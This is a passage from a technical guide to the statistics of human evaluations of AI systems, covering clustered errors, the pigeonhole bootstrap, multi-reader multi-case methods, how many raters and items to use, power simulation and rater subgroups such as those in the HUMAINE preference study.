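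With three raters and 100 items, the worked example gives an average standard error of about 0.147, close to the true 0.153. But the estimate would vary widely between studies, because its largest term is based on only three raters. The usual threshold of 1.96 would give false positives about 14% of the time. Using the t-distribution with two degrees of freedom raises the threshold to 4.30, which cuts false positives to about 1%, but a system then needs a lead of roughly 0.63 points on a five-point scale for the difference to be significant.

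Because of the subtraction, the estimated variance can be negative. According to Cameron and colleagues, this is uncommon and mostly happens with very few groups, when one of the two kinds of clustering doesn't matter. They suggest using the larger of the rater-only and item-only standard errors instead.

### The pigeonhole bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. Drawing individual judgements would repeat the pooled t-test's mistake, since it breaks up each rater's shared preference. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, draws whole raters and whole items:

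1. Draw as many items as the study had, with replacement.
2. Separately draw as many raters as the study had, with replacement.
3. Keep every judgement whose rater and item were both drawn. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains, a rater drawn twice and an item drawn three times give six copies of their judgement.
4. Calculate the mean difference, and repeat the whole process many times. The standard deviation of these means is the standard error.

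One resample of the invented table might contain rater 1 twice and rater 2 once, with items 1, 3, 3 and 4. Its mean difference is 17/12 = 1.42, well above the original 0.75, because rater 1, who liked A most, counts twice.

No bootstrap can be exactly right for crossed data. Owen cites a proof of this by McCullagh (2000), which holds even for a complete table with equal variances. With many raters and items, the pigeonhole bootstrap's variance for a complete table is approximately

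$$\frac{\sigma^2_a}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_b}{K} + \frac{3\sigma^2_e}{NK}$$

It counts the leftover noise three times, so the standard error is slightly too large. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) describes the method as usually only mildly conservative, including for sparse data. The paper also extends it to more than two overlapping factors by weighting each judgement by the product of separate random weights. A study could then resample raters, items and the people who wrote the human answers together.

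Owen tried the method on 100 million film ratings from Netflix, where Sunday ratings averaged 0.02 stars higher than Tuesday ratings. The difference was about eight times its standard deviation across ten resamples, so it was unlikely to be due to which customers and films happened to be in the data.

Most human evaluations are nothing like Netflix, and with few raters there is an error in the opposite direction. Owen's exact formula implies that, in a complete table, the bootstrap captures only $(K-1)/K$ of the variance from raters' preferences. For three raters that is two thirds. In the worked example, the two errors happen to offset each other:

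| Source of variance | True contribution | Average bootstrap estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Raters | 0.0133 | 0.0089 |
| Leftover noise | 0.0050 | 0.0116 |
| Total | 0.0233 | 0.0254 |

With 1,000 items instead of 100, the noise nearly disappears and can't make up for the missing rater variance, so the bootstrap's standard error is about 0.103 against a true 0.120. The method is therefore conservative with many raters but can understate the uncertainty with three, especially if they judged many items. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method gives valid inferences as the numbers of groups grow, but this offers little assurance for a study with three raters.

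The bootstrap is useful for statistics with no simple standard error, such as Krippendorff's alpha or a system's rank, but resampling raters can distort majority votes. When a researcher draws three raters with replacement from a panel of three, 78% of resamples include at least one rater more than once, and that rater then decides every yes-or-no vote. On average, the resampled harm rate is 7/9 of the average of the raters' individual harm rates plus 2/9 of the original majority-vote rate.

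### Three ways to resample raters

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* compares three resampling schemes that differ in what they preserve about each rater. All three sample with replacement, and the researcher chooses the number of items and the number of ratings per item.

| | Raters tracked across items | Raters redrawn within each item | Raters drawn in batches |
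|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Draw items | Draw items | Draw batches of items |
| Step 2 | Draw one panel from all the raters | For each drawn item, draw a new panel from the people who rated it | Draw items within each batch |
| Step 3 | Keep the panel's ratings of every drawn item | Keep each panel's ratings of its own item | For each batch, draw one panel from its raters and keep their ratings of its drawn items |

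The tracked scheme is the pigeonhole bootstrap with adjustable sample sizes. The batch scheme suits data in which separate groups of people rated separate sets of items. Redrawing raters within each item treats a rater's judgements on different items as unrelated, even though it resamples both items and raters. In the worked example, its standard error would be about 0.115, only a little better than the per-item t-test's 0.100.

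The researchers applied the schemes to three data sets. In DICES, 123 people all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with AI systems. In the Stanford Toxicity data, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20. In D3code, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness. The researchers used only the within-item scheme on D3code.

The comparisons were simulated and involved no real AI systems. The researchers drew one set of human ratings as the reference and another as "system A". They made "system B" in the same way, then replaced a fixed share of its responses at random, so A was better by construction. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting and compared the differences with those from shuffled versions of A and B. Earlier simulations of this kind had ignored raters' identities.

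The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that gave p < 0.05 when 30% of B's responses were random. Accuracy and recall use the most common label for each item, while mean absolute error compares the full distributions of labels.

| Data set and measure | Raters redrawn within items | Raters tracked (DICES) or in batches (Toxicity) |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (p = 0.019) | 5,000 (p = 0.045) |
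| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 (p = 0.020) | 1,000 (p = 0.032) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (p = 0.035) | 2,500 (p = 0.009) |
| Toxicity, recall | 500 (p = 0.028) | 2,500 (p = 0.007) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 (p = 0.011) | 1,000 (p = 0.034) |
| D3code, accuracy | 10,000 (p = 0.018) | – |
| D3code, mean absolute error | 1,000 (p = 0.034) | – |

Tracking raters raised the p-values on DICES and the required budgets on Toxicity, where four of the eight measures needed five times as many ratings. The gap widened when B's flaws were smaller. With 20% of responses random, accuracy on DICES reached significance at 25,000 ratings when the simulation redrew raters within items, but not at 50,000 when it tracked them.

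The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The researchers tried only nine budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so an apparent fivefold increase from 500 to 2,500 could be anything from twofold to tenfold. Each entry also reports the best result over 15 choices of ratings per item. B's errors were random, whereas a real system's flaws may bother some raters much more than others.

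The best number of ratings per item depended on the measure and the data set. On DICES, 40 ratings per item worked best for mean absolute error when raters were redrawn, and 100 worked best when they were tracked. On Toxicity, a single rating per item worked best for accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall) under both schemes. The researchers recommend that data set creators seriously consider collecting more ratings per item, but the Toxicity results don't support this for every measure.

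Having few real raters may explain part of the contrast. A simulation can draw 40 ratings of a comment that only a few people rated, but most will be copies. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those for Toxicity. They acknowledge that drawing extra ratings from a small pool is a poor substitute for recruiting more people, and that their schemes may need adapting for sparse or overlapping layouts.

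### Multi-reader, multi-case studies in medicine

Radiologists have dealt with crossed ratings for decades. To compare two imaging methods, researchers ask several doctors ("readers") to examine images of the same patients ("cases") from both methods and rate how likely each patient is to have the disease. Readers correspond to raters, cases to items, and imaging methods to AI systems.

The usual outcome is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case above a healthy one. AUC describes a whole set of ratings, so a researcher can't just subtract one judgement from another. *Chapter 17 Significance Testing using the DBM Method* describes how Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz solved this in 1992 with the jackknife, which recalculates the AUC leaving out one case at a time. If a reader's AUC is 0.900 on 100 cases and 0.899 without a particular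 case, that case gets a "pseudovalue" of 100 × 0.900 − 99 × 0.899 = 0.999. The researcher then analyses the pseudovalues like ordinary scores, with readers and cases as random factors.

Obuchowski and Rockette's 1995 method works with each reader's AUC directly. In the version given by Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, the variance of the difference between two imaging methods is

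$$\hat V = \frac{2}{K}\Big[MS + \max\{K(\mathrm{Cov}_2 - \mathrm{Cov}_3),\, 0\}\Big]$$

$MS$ measures how much the difference between methods varies from reader to reader, and $2MS/K$ is the squared standard error of a t-test with one difference per reader. The other part accounts for the readers having seen the same cases. $\mathrm{Cov}_2$ is the covariance between two readers' errors when they use the same imaging method, and $\mathrm{Cov}_3$ is the covariance when they use different methods.

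The same formula works for average ratings of AI systems. In the worked example, the reader part is 0.0183 and the shared-item part is 0.0050, which add up to the true 0.0233. The method's formula for degrees of freedom gives $2 \times (0.0233/0.0183)^2 \approx 3.2$, the same as the mixed-effects model.

In Hillis's simulations with two equally accurate imaging methods, the false positive rate was 6.1–6.4% with three readers and about 5% with five or ten. The "max" in the formula matters when the methods are nearly identical. Without it, about 10% of simulated studies with three readers and 50 cases had a negative variance estimate.

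Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and limiting the claim to them. Their example starts from a study in which five radiologists compared two kinds of MRI on 114 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, a new study with five readers would need 213 cases, or 126 if the claim covered only those five. With three readers, 2,000 cases would not be enough for the general claim.

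This is now routine practice. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues reviewed how well such studies reported their methods as early as 2014, in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*. Medical researchers also use the approach to test whether AI helps doctors. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* applies the Obuchowski–Rockette method with random readers and cases, and *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* uses the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method through the R package MRMCaov. Chatbot evaluators could use the approach for any score they can calculate separately for each rater and system, such as the share of outputs a rater calls harmful.

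### How these methods compare with mixed-effects models

The table shows the methods' results on the worked example with three raters. The standard errors are for 100 items, where the true standard error is 0.153. The false positive rates should be 5%. The two resampling rows use a threshold of 1.96.

| Method | Typical standard error | False positives, 100 items | False positives, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
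| Raters redrawn within each item | 0.115 | 14% | 55% |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | 0.159 | 6% | 19% |
| Clustered errors, threshold 1.96 | 0.147 | 14% | 18% |
| Clustered errors, threshold 4.30 | 0.147 | 1% | 4% |
| Mixed-effects model with slopes | 0.153 | 6% | 7% |

The mixed-effects model does best here partly because the example satisfies its assumptions that effects are normally distributed and variances are the same for everyone. Clustered errors and the pigeonhole bootstrap require neither assumption. In one set of simulations by Cameron and colleagues, where the amount of noise varied between observations, a correction based on a random-effects model gave false positives at least 8.5% of the time. Clustered errors with the raised threshold did better in every design.

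Unequal variances are plausible in crowdsourced data, where the busiest workers may also have the most unusual preferences. A mixed-effects model normally estimates one variance for all raters, but busy raters have more influence on a plain average. Owen shows that a pooled variance can then understate the uncertainty of that average. Clustered errors and the pigeonhole bootstrap avoid this by weighting each rater's deviation by the number of ratings they gave.

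Clustered errors and the bootstrap change the interval but not the estimate. In the earlier example where one rater supplied 60% of the comparisons, either method would widen the interval around the plain average, but that rater would keep 60% of the weight. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about raters in general could average each person's differences and give everyone equal weight, then resample raters and items to get the standard error. This works well if everyone rated a fair number of items, but someone who rated only two would count as much as someone who rated 200.

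The pigeonhole bootstrap is a useful check on a mixed-effects model when there are a few dozen raters. If the two methods give very different results, that is a reason to look for unusual raters or uneven workloads. Agreement between them is much less reassuring with only three raters, because both methods use the same three people to estimate how much people's preferences vary.

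## How many raters and how many items

A researcher with a fixed budget has to decide how many people to hire, how many items to use and how many people should judge each item. The variance formula from the paired t-test can compare the options. If $K$ raters share $J$ judgements of $N$ items equally, and a judgement means one rater's scores for both systems on one item, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_b}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{J}$$

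The budget fixes $J$, which leaves $N$ and $K$ to choose. The table shows five ways to split 300 judgements, using the variances from the worked example (0.5, 0.04 and 1.5). The last column is the approximate chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points, allowing for the degrees of freedom.

| Raters | Items | Ratings per item | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 0.153 | 29% |
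| 3 | 300 | 1 | 0.141 | 24% |
| 30 | 100 | 3 | 0.106 | 79% |
| 30 | 300 | 1 | 0.089 | 90% |
| 300 | 300 | 1 | 0.082 | 95% |

Using 30 raters instead of three cuts the standard error by about a third. Collecting one rating per item instead of three cuts it by 7% with three raters and 16% with 30. So the total number of raters matters more here than the number of ratings per item, though papers report ratings per item more often.

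The second row has a smaller standard error than the first but slightly less power. When three raters each have their own items, the test uses three rater averages, so it has two degrees of freedom and requires a lead of 4.3 standard errors for significance. The crossed study requires only 3.1. Neither layout has much chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference, and adding prompts would hardly help, since power with three raters would be only about 32% even with unlimited prompts.

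### What raters and items cost

The last row of the table is the most precise but also the least practical, because recruiting and training 300 people for one judgement each would be expensive. Suppose that adding a rater costs as much as $c$ judgements. If every item gets one rating, the best number of items per rater is

$$n = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_e}{\sigma^2_b}}$$

With $c = 8$, the best workload is $\sqrt{8 \times 50} = 20$ prompts per rater, whatever the total budget. Fifteen raters with 20 prompts each would supply the 300 judgements and give about 82% power. If raters' preferences varied as much as in the emoji study, where $\sigma^2_b$ was about 0.135, the best workload would fall to 11 prompts.

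Items can be expensive too, for example if a doctor has to write each case. If a new item costs as much as $q$ judgements and the number of raters is fixed, the best number of ratings per item is $\sqrt{q\,\sigma^2_e/\sigma^2_a}$. In the worked example this is $\sqrt{3q}$, so three ratings per item are best when $q = 3$. When prompts are nearly free, as they often are, one rating per item is enough.

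### Evidence for one rating per item

Steen and Markert compared nested and crossed designs using the statistical model they had fitted to their ratings of summaries. They simulated studies with 3 to 60 raters, each judging five documents, and kept the number of judgements equal. The nested designs always had more power, especially when there were few judgements. (They took the sizes of the differences between systems from their own data, which probably makes the power figures too high, but the comparison between designs is still useful.)

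They also drew small nested and crossed samples from their real ratings and checked how closely the systems' averages matched those of the full study. The nested samples did at least as well as the crossed ones on every task, and usually better. This fits their earlier finding that system averages can be reliable even when raters disagree about individual summaries.

Steen and Markert cite a theoretical result by Judd and colleagues (2017) that nested designs are always more powerful for the same number of judgements. The first two rows of the table are an exception, because the raters have 100 items each and their preferences are the main source of error. With five documents per rater, the choice of documents matters much more, and so does spreading the judgements over more documents.

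Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied the question using machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a formula turned the number and severity of errors into a score. For each of 181 documents, three translators judged every system's version. There were 15 systems and seven translators for English–German, and 13 systems and six translators for English–Chinese.

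Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured stability as the probability that a second study puts every pair of systems in the same order wherever the first study found a significant difference, so a single reversed pair counts as a failure. In both languages, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents.

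All the simulated studies drew on the same six or seven translators, so the result is about how to spread ratings over documents, but can't show how much a ranking would change with new translators. Riley and colleagues also warn that their raters were experts who knew the task well, and that non-experts might need a different design.

Two of their other findings are about who should rate what:

- One person should rate all the systems' outputs for a given input. In English–German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning outputs to raters at random. It also makes paired differences possible.
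- Equal workloads made rankings more stable in English–German but less stable in English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, and blame the second result on noisy judgements of individual documents. The variance formula supports them. If one of three raters does 60% of the work and the others do 20% each, a plain average contains as much variance from raters' preferences as an equal split among 2.3 people.

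*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimates that when two summarisation systems differ by 1 to 2 points on ROUGE-1, an automatic measure of word overlap, the power to separate them is about 20% with 100 summaries and 50% with 500. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that favours labelling more items over relabelling the same ones, if the budget is large enough and certain assumptions about binary comparisons hold.

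### Evidence for many ratings per item

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted probability distributions to human ratings of offensive tweets and toxic comments, then simulated new ratings from them. System A's responses came from the same distribution as the human raters' and system B's came from a distorted version, so a good test should find A closer to the human ratings.

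For each item, Homan and colleagues averaged the human ratings and each system's responses, and measured the distance between the averages. With the total number of ratings fixed, p-values fell as they concentrated them on fewer items, and as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to get a significant result. But when they counted the items on which each system came closer to the human average, having more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

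Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, did the same for labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic", using budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings with 1 to 500 ratings per item. Both this study and the earlier one came from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. Accuracy is the share of items on which a system's most common response matches the most common human label. Total variation adds up the differences between the two full distributions of labels. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result when noise replaced 30% of B's label distribution, and the best number of ratings per item at that budget.

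| Data set | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness in 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

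Pandita and colleagues conclude that more than ten ratings per item is often best, and that 1,000 ratings in total can be enough with a suitable measure.

These designs use very few items. A budget of 1,000 with 120 ratings per item covers eight comments, and a budget of 250 with 240 ratings per item covers one tweet. That works in the simulation because B has noise added on every item, so the flaw shows up in almost any small set of items. A real system may do well on most prompts and fail badly on a few, and a sample of eight prompts could easily include none of those few. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore other kinds of error or check the results against newly collected data.

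The advantage of many ratings per item also depends on the metric. For total variation at the same budgets, confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight ratings per item. In another simulation, with 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, A had the better total variation 86% of the time with one rating per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. A had the better accuracy 86% of the time with one rating per item and 65% with ten.

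### Why the recommendations differ

The two groups of studies estimate different things. Steen and Markert and Riley and colleagues asked which system's outputs people rate more highly. Homan and colleagues and Pandita and colleagues simulated systems that produce ratings or labels themselves, and asked how closely these resemble human ones, which is the right question for a toxicity classifier or an automatic judge. Korn and Welty (2026) give similar advice in *Building better AI benchmarks*, their summary of the Google research. They recommend more items when the goal is to match the majority vote, and more raters per item when the goal is to capture the range of opinion.

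A mean score averages all the judgements, so an item with one rating contributes a noisy but unbiased value. The error in a distance between distributions doesn't average out across items. Suppose that 70% of people would call each comment in a set toxic. System A correctly predicts 70% for every comment, and system B predicts 100%. With one human rating per comment, the observed share is always 0% or 100%, so A never matches it exactly but B often does. The table gives the average total variation, where lower is better.

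| Human ratings per comment | A (predicts 70%) | B (predicts 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.60 |

With one rating per comment, B looks better no matter how many comments the study includes. Three ratings per comment put the systems in the right order, but A's distance is still 0.41 when it should be zero. Reporting how far a system is from the distribution of human opinion therefore requires many ratings per item.

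A researcher who only wants to know which system is closer can instead score each human rating as 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic, then take the squared difference from the system's prediction. With one rating per comment, this averages 0.21 for A and 0.30 for B, which is the correct order. The researcher could then spend the rest of the budget on more comments.

In both simulations, part of the benefit of extra ratings may come from the extra system responses drawn with them. The researchers drew as many responses from each system as from the human raters, so 100 ratings per item also meant 100 responses from A and 100 from B. Averaging those responses reduces the systems' randomness, which an evaluator can usually do cheaply by running the systems again.

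Neither simulation accounted for people who rate more than one item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, which accounts for them, still found that the best number of ratings depends on the measure. For comparing mean scores, the variance formula already includes raters' preferences, and under it, adding raters helps more than adding ratings of each item.

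### When raters need to overlap

In a fully nested design, a rater who gives low scores may be harsh or may have received poor outputs, and you can't tell which from the ratings. This ambiguity doesn't affect the difference between two systems if every rater scores both. But many-facet Rasch models, Krippendorff's alpha and checks for careless raters all need several ratings of the same output.

The translators overlapped differently in the two translation data sets. For English–German, Riley and colleagues rotated the translators through seven batches of documents, so translators A, B and C rated the first batch, B, C and D the second, and so on. We can therefore compare any two translators' severity, directly or through a chain of shared documents. For English–Chinese, one trio rated half of the documents and another trio rated the rest. We can't tell whether a difference between the trios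 comes from the translators or the documents unless we assume that both halves were equally difficult.

A modest overlap costs little if the researcher spreads it out. Take the worked example with 30 raters who judge ten prompts each:

| Overlap | Different prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0.089 |
| Each rater shares two prompts with each of two neighbours | 240 | 0.093 |
| All raters share the same two prompts | 242 | 0.133 |

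The last layout does badly because two shared prompts supply a fifth of all the judgements, so a plain average depends heavily on them. Leaving those two prompts out of the comparison would reduce the standard error to 0.098. Sharing prompts between neighbouring raters avoids the problem, but severity estimates for raters at opposite ends of the chain will be less precise than if everyone had judged the same prompts.

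### Power by simulation

The formula assumes equal workloads and a simple average. For an ordinal model, an uneven design or a planned rule for dropping random effects, it is easier to simulate the whole study. Card and colleagues give a general procedure, which for human ratings works like this:

1. Choose the smallest difference between the systems that would matter.
2. Take the other quantities from a pilot study or similar published data. For two systems, these are the baseline score, the variances of rater severity and item difficulty, the variances of the rater-by-system and item-by-system effects, and the leftover variance.
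3. Generate an artificial data set with the planned number of raters and items.
4. Run exactly the analysis planned for the real data, and record whether it finds a significant difference in the right direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times. The share of successes is the power.

The result is only as accurate as the values in step 2, and a pilot with three raters gives a poor estimate of how much preferences vary. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of plausible values. The table shows power across such a range for 300 judgements and a true difference of 0.3 points, with every rater judging their own prompts.

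| Standard deviation of raters' preferences | 3 raters, 100 prompts each | 15 raters, 20 each | 30 raters, 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 39% | 90% | 93% |
| 0.2 points | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.4 points | 11% | 56% | 75% |
| 0.6 points | 8% | 36% | 56% |

Fifteen raters are enough if the standard deviation is 0.2 but not if it is 0.4, and both values are within the range that Card and colleagues found in real data sets. Thirty raters are a safer choice when the researcher doesn't know the standard deviation. If power is still too low at plausible values, the researcher can seek a larger budget or aim to detect only larger differences.

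Card and colleagues' simulations suggest that the usual study is far too small. With their high-variance settings, a study with three raters and 100 items had adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a 0–1 scale, which is 0.8 points on a 1–5 scale. With the low-variance settings, detecting a difference of 0.05 (0.2 points on the 1–5 scale) took at least ten ratings for each of 100 items.

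They conclude that studies need more raters per item. This seems to contradict the case for single ratings, but they didn't hold the budget fixed. In a fully crossed study, adding a rater also increases the ratings per item and the total number of judgements. Spreading the same number of judgements over more raters provides much of the benefit without a larger budget.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In the worked example with three raters and 100 shared prompts, a lead typically has to reach about 0.47 points to be significant. If the true difference is 0.3, most studies that find a significant difference will exaggerate it. Card and colleagues call this a type M (magnitude) error.

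### Projecting reliability

Generalizability theory, long used in language testing, offers a way to plan studies with the same variances, but its target is the reliability of the scores. A G-study first estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. A D-study then uses those estimates to project how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of raters or items.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates this with simulated data, in which three human raters score 120 requests written by learners of English. The variance was 0.871 between requests, 0.145 between raters' severities, and 0.391 for everything else, including raters' reactions to particular requests. If $K$ people rate every request, the reliability of their average for ranking requests is

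$$\frac{0.871}{0.871 + 0.391/K}$$

This gives 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for three. Five would give 0.92, so each extra rater adds less than the one before. The formula omits severity because it shifts all of a rater's scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the scores had to meet a fixed pass mark, severity would count as error, and the reliability would be 0.62 with one rater and 0.83 with three.

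D-studies can also show when repetition is wasteful. Kishore also simulated AI raters. Running one AI rater five times with the same instructions raised reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four runs spread over two AI raters and two versions of the instructions gave 0.88. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar result on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a D-study's allocation, which put the budget first into new questions and then into different wordings of the instructions.

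Kishore's 0.87 is the reliability of scores for individual requests, and it doesn't apply to comparisons of systems. The reliability of a comparison depends on the variance of the true differences between systems, with the squared standard error of the comparison as the error term. If the true differences between pairs of systems had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the worked example's three raters and 100 shared prompts would give a reliability of $0.09/(0.09 + 0.0233) = 0.79$. Thirty raters with ten prompts each would give 0.92 with the same number of judgements.

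## When raters differ in values or interpretation

Adding raters makes the average difference between two systems more precise, but it doesn't show whether that average describes any individual rater. Suppose 60% of raters score system A one point higher than system B on every prompt, and the other 40% score B two points higher. With a large panel, a majority vote picks A every time. The mean difference is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$, so B wins by 0.2 points on average, even though no rater thinks B is only slightly better.

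Unlike the vote, the mean reflects how strongly people feel, but it counts two points from one person the same as one point from each of two others. That may be wrong if the people who prefer B use more of the scale without feeling more strongly.

A mixed-effects model would put B ahead by 0.2 points and estimate that raters' preferences have a standard deviation of 1.47 points, about twice the largest value in Card and colleagues' data sets. A spread that large should make a researcher suspicious. But the model assumes that preferences are normally distributed, which would imply that 45% of people prefer A and 26% are within half a point of indifference, when in fact 60% prefer A and none are within half a point of indifference.

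With enough raters, the standard error of the mean is still about right, so the test itself is sound. Letting everyone choose their own system would raise the average rating by 0.6 points compared with giving everyone B. But with 30 raters, about 90% of studies would find no significant difference in average rating, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that people don't mind which system they get.

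### Looking for camps

The simplest check is to average each rater's differences and plot one point per rater. Here the points would cluster around 1 and −2 if each rater judged enough prompts. The figures in the table include the item and leftover noise from the worked example (a combined variance of 2.0), and each rater judges a different set of prompts.

| Prompts per rater | Noise in a rater's average (standard deviation) | Peaks in the plot | Raters who appear to prefer A |
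|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 2 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.32 | 2 | 60% |

So using many raters with one prompt each gives the most precise mean, but the researcher can't see the camps, or even that most raters prefer A. Twenty prompts per rater are plenty here, but two equal camps only 0.4 points apart would need more than 50 before the plot had two peaks. The researcher should plot each rater's raw average as well as the mixed model's estimate, because shrinkage pulls the estimates towards −0.2, where there are no raters.

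A mixture model makes the check more formal. It replaces the single normal distribution of preferences with two or more and estimates the centre and size of each, usually with the same alternating algorithm as Dawid–Skene. It also estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each camp. For example, a rater whose five comparisons average −0.6 has a 41% chance of belonging to the camp that prefers A.

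A single skewed population of raters can make two distributions fit better than one, so a better fit doesn't prove that there are two camps. The evidence is stronger if the researcher sorts raters into camps using half of their prompts and finds the same division in the other half.

Researchers also look for opposing views on single items, where the data are much thinner. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, point out that the usual tests for two peaks are unstable with about five raters per item. They propose an opposition index instead:

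$$2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

The three terms are the shares of raters who chose the low end, the high end and the middle of the scale. If three of five raters call a comment inoffensive and two call it offensive, the index is 0.8 out of 1. But five raters who all found the comment borderline and guessed could easily produce the same split. The index also doesn't measure whether the same raters agree with each other on other items, which they would have to do to count as a camp.

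Whatever the plot shows, the write-up can include the share of raters who prefer each system and their average margin. "60% preferred A, by one point on average, and 40% preferred B, by two" is more informative than "B led by 0.2". With 30 raters, the 95% interval for the 60% runs from about 42% to 78%.

### Rater groups and population weights

If the researcher knows something about the raters, such as their age or profession, the mixed model can test whether it predicts their preferences:

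`rating ~ system * group + (1 + system | rater) + (1 + system | item)`

The asterisk adds an average severity for each group and an interaction, which is the difference between the groups' preferences. Suppose 80% of younger raters but only 40% of older raters belong to the camp that prefers A. Younger raters then prefer A by 0.4 points on average, and older raters prefer B by 0.8. This group effect is large, but age explains only 17% of the variance in preferences, and both age groups contain both camps.

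The rater terms have to stay in the model here too. In *Who and What*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed data sets of harmful language with random intercepts for raters and items. In the two they analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. Earlier researchers had found such effects in one of these data sets using a model with no rater intercept, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that the missing intercept may explain the difference. But their priors push small effects strongly towards zero, so they may have missed some real ones.

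They did find interactions. For instance, hateful words raised older raters' offensiveness scores more than younger raters'. But the model had no random slope for how strongly each rater reacts to such words, so the objection to comparing systems without rater slopes also applies to these interactions.

Group effects matter for the overall result when the panel doesn't resemble the population. In the example, if three quarters of the panel were young but only half of the population is, A would appear to lead by 0.1 when B actually leads by 0.2. Post-stratification corrects this by estimating the difference within each group and weighting the groups by their shares of the population. The resulting estimate is less precise than one from a balanced panel. With 100 raters, its standard error would be about 0.16, compared with 0.13 for a panel with equal numbers from each group. Weighting also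 can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded.

### HUMAINE

HUMAINE is the largest application of these ideas to chatbots. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ran it at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, and describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and compared 28 systems. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed systems for at least three turns, then picked a winner or called a tie on four specific qualities and overall.

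The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry model with ties and group effects. For a participant comparing systems A and B,

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_A - u_B)$$

where $\theta$ is a system's baseline strength and $u$ is the sum of its adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and political group. The probabilities of A winning, a tie and B winning are proportional to $e^{\eta}$, $\nu$ and $e^{-\eta}$, where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. If $\nu$ is 0.22 and $\eta$ is 0.2, A wins 54% of the time, B wins 36% and the rest are ties. For the overall ranking, Petrova and colleagues averaged the partially pooled adjustments using census weights.

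Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 systems. Age changed the ranking most. A system's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older group.

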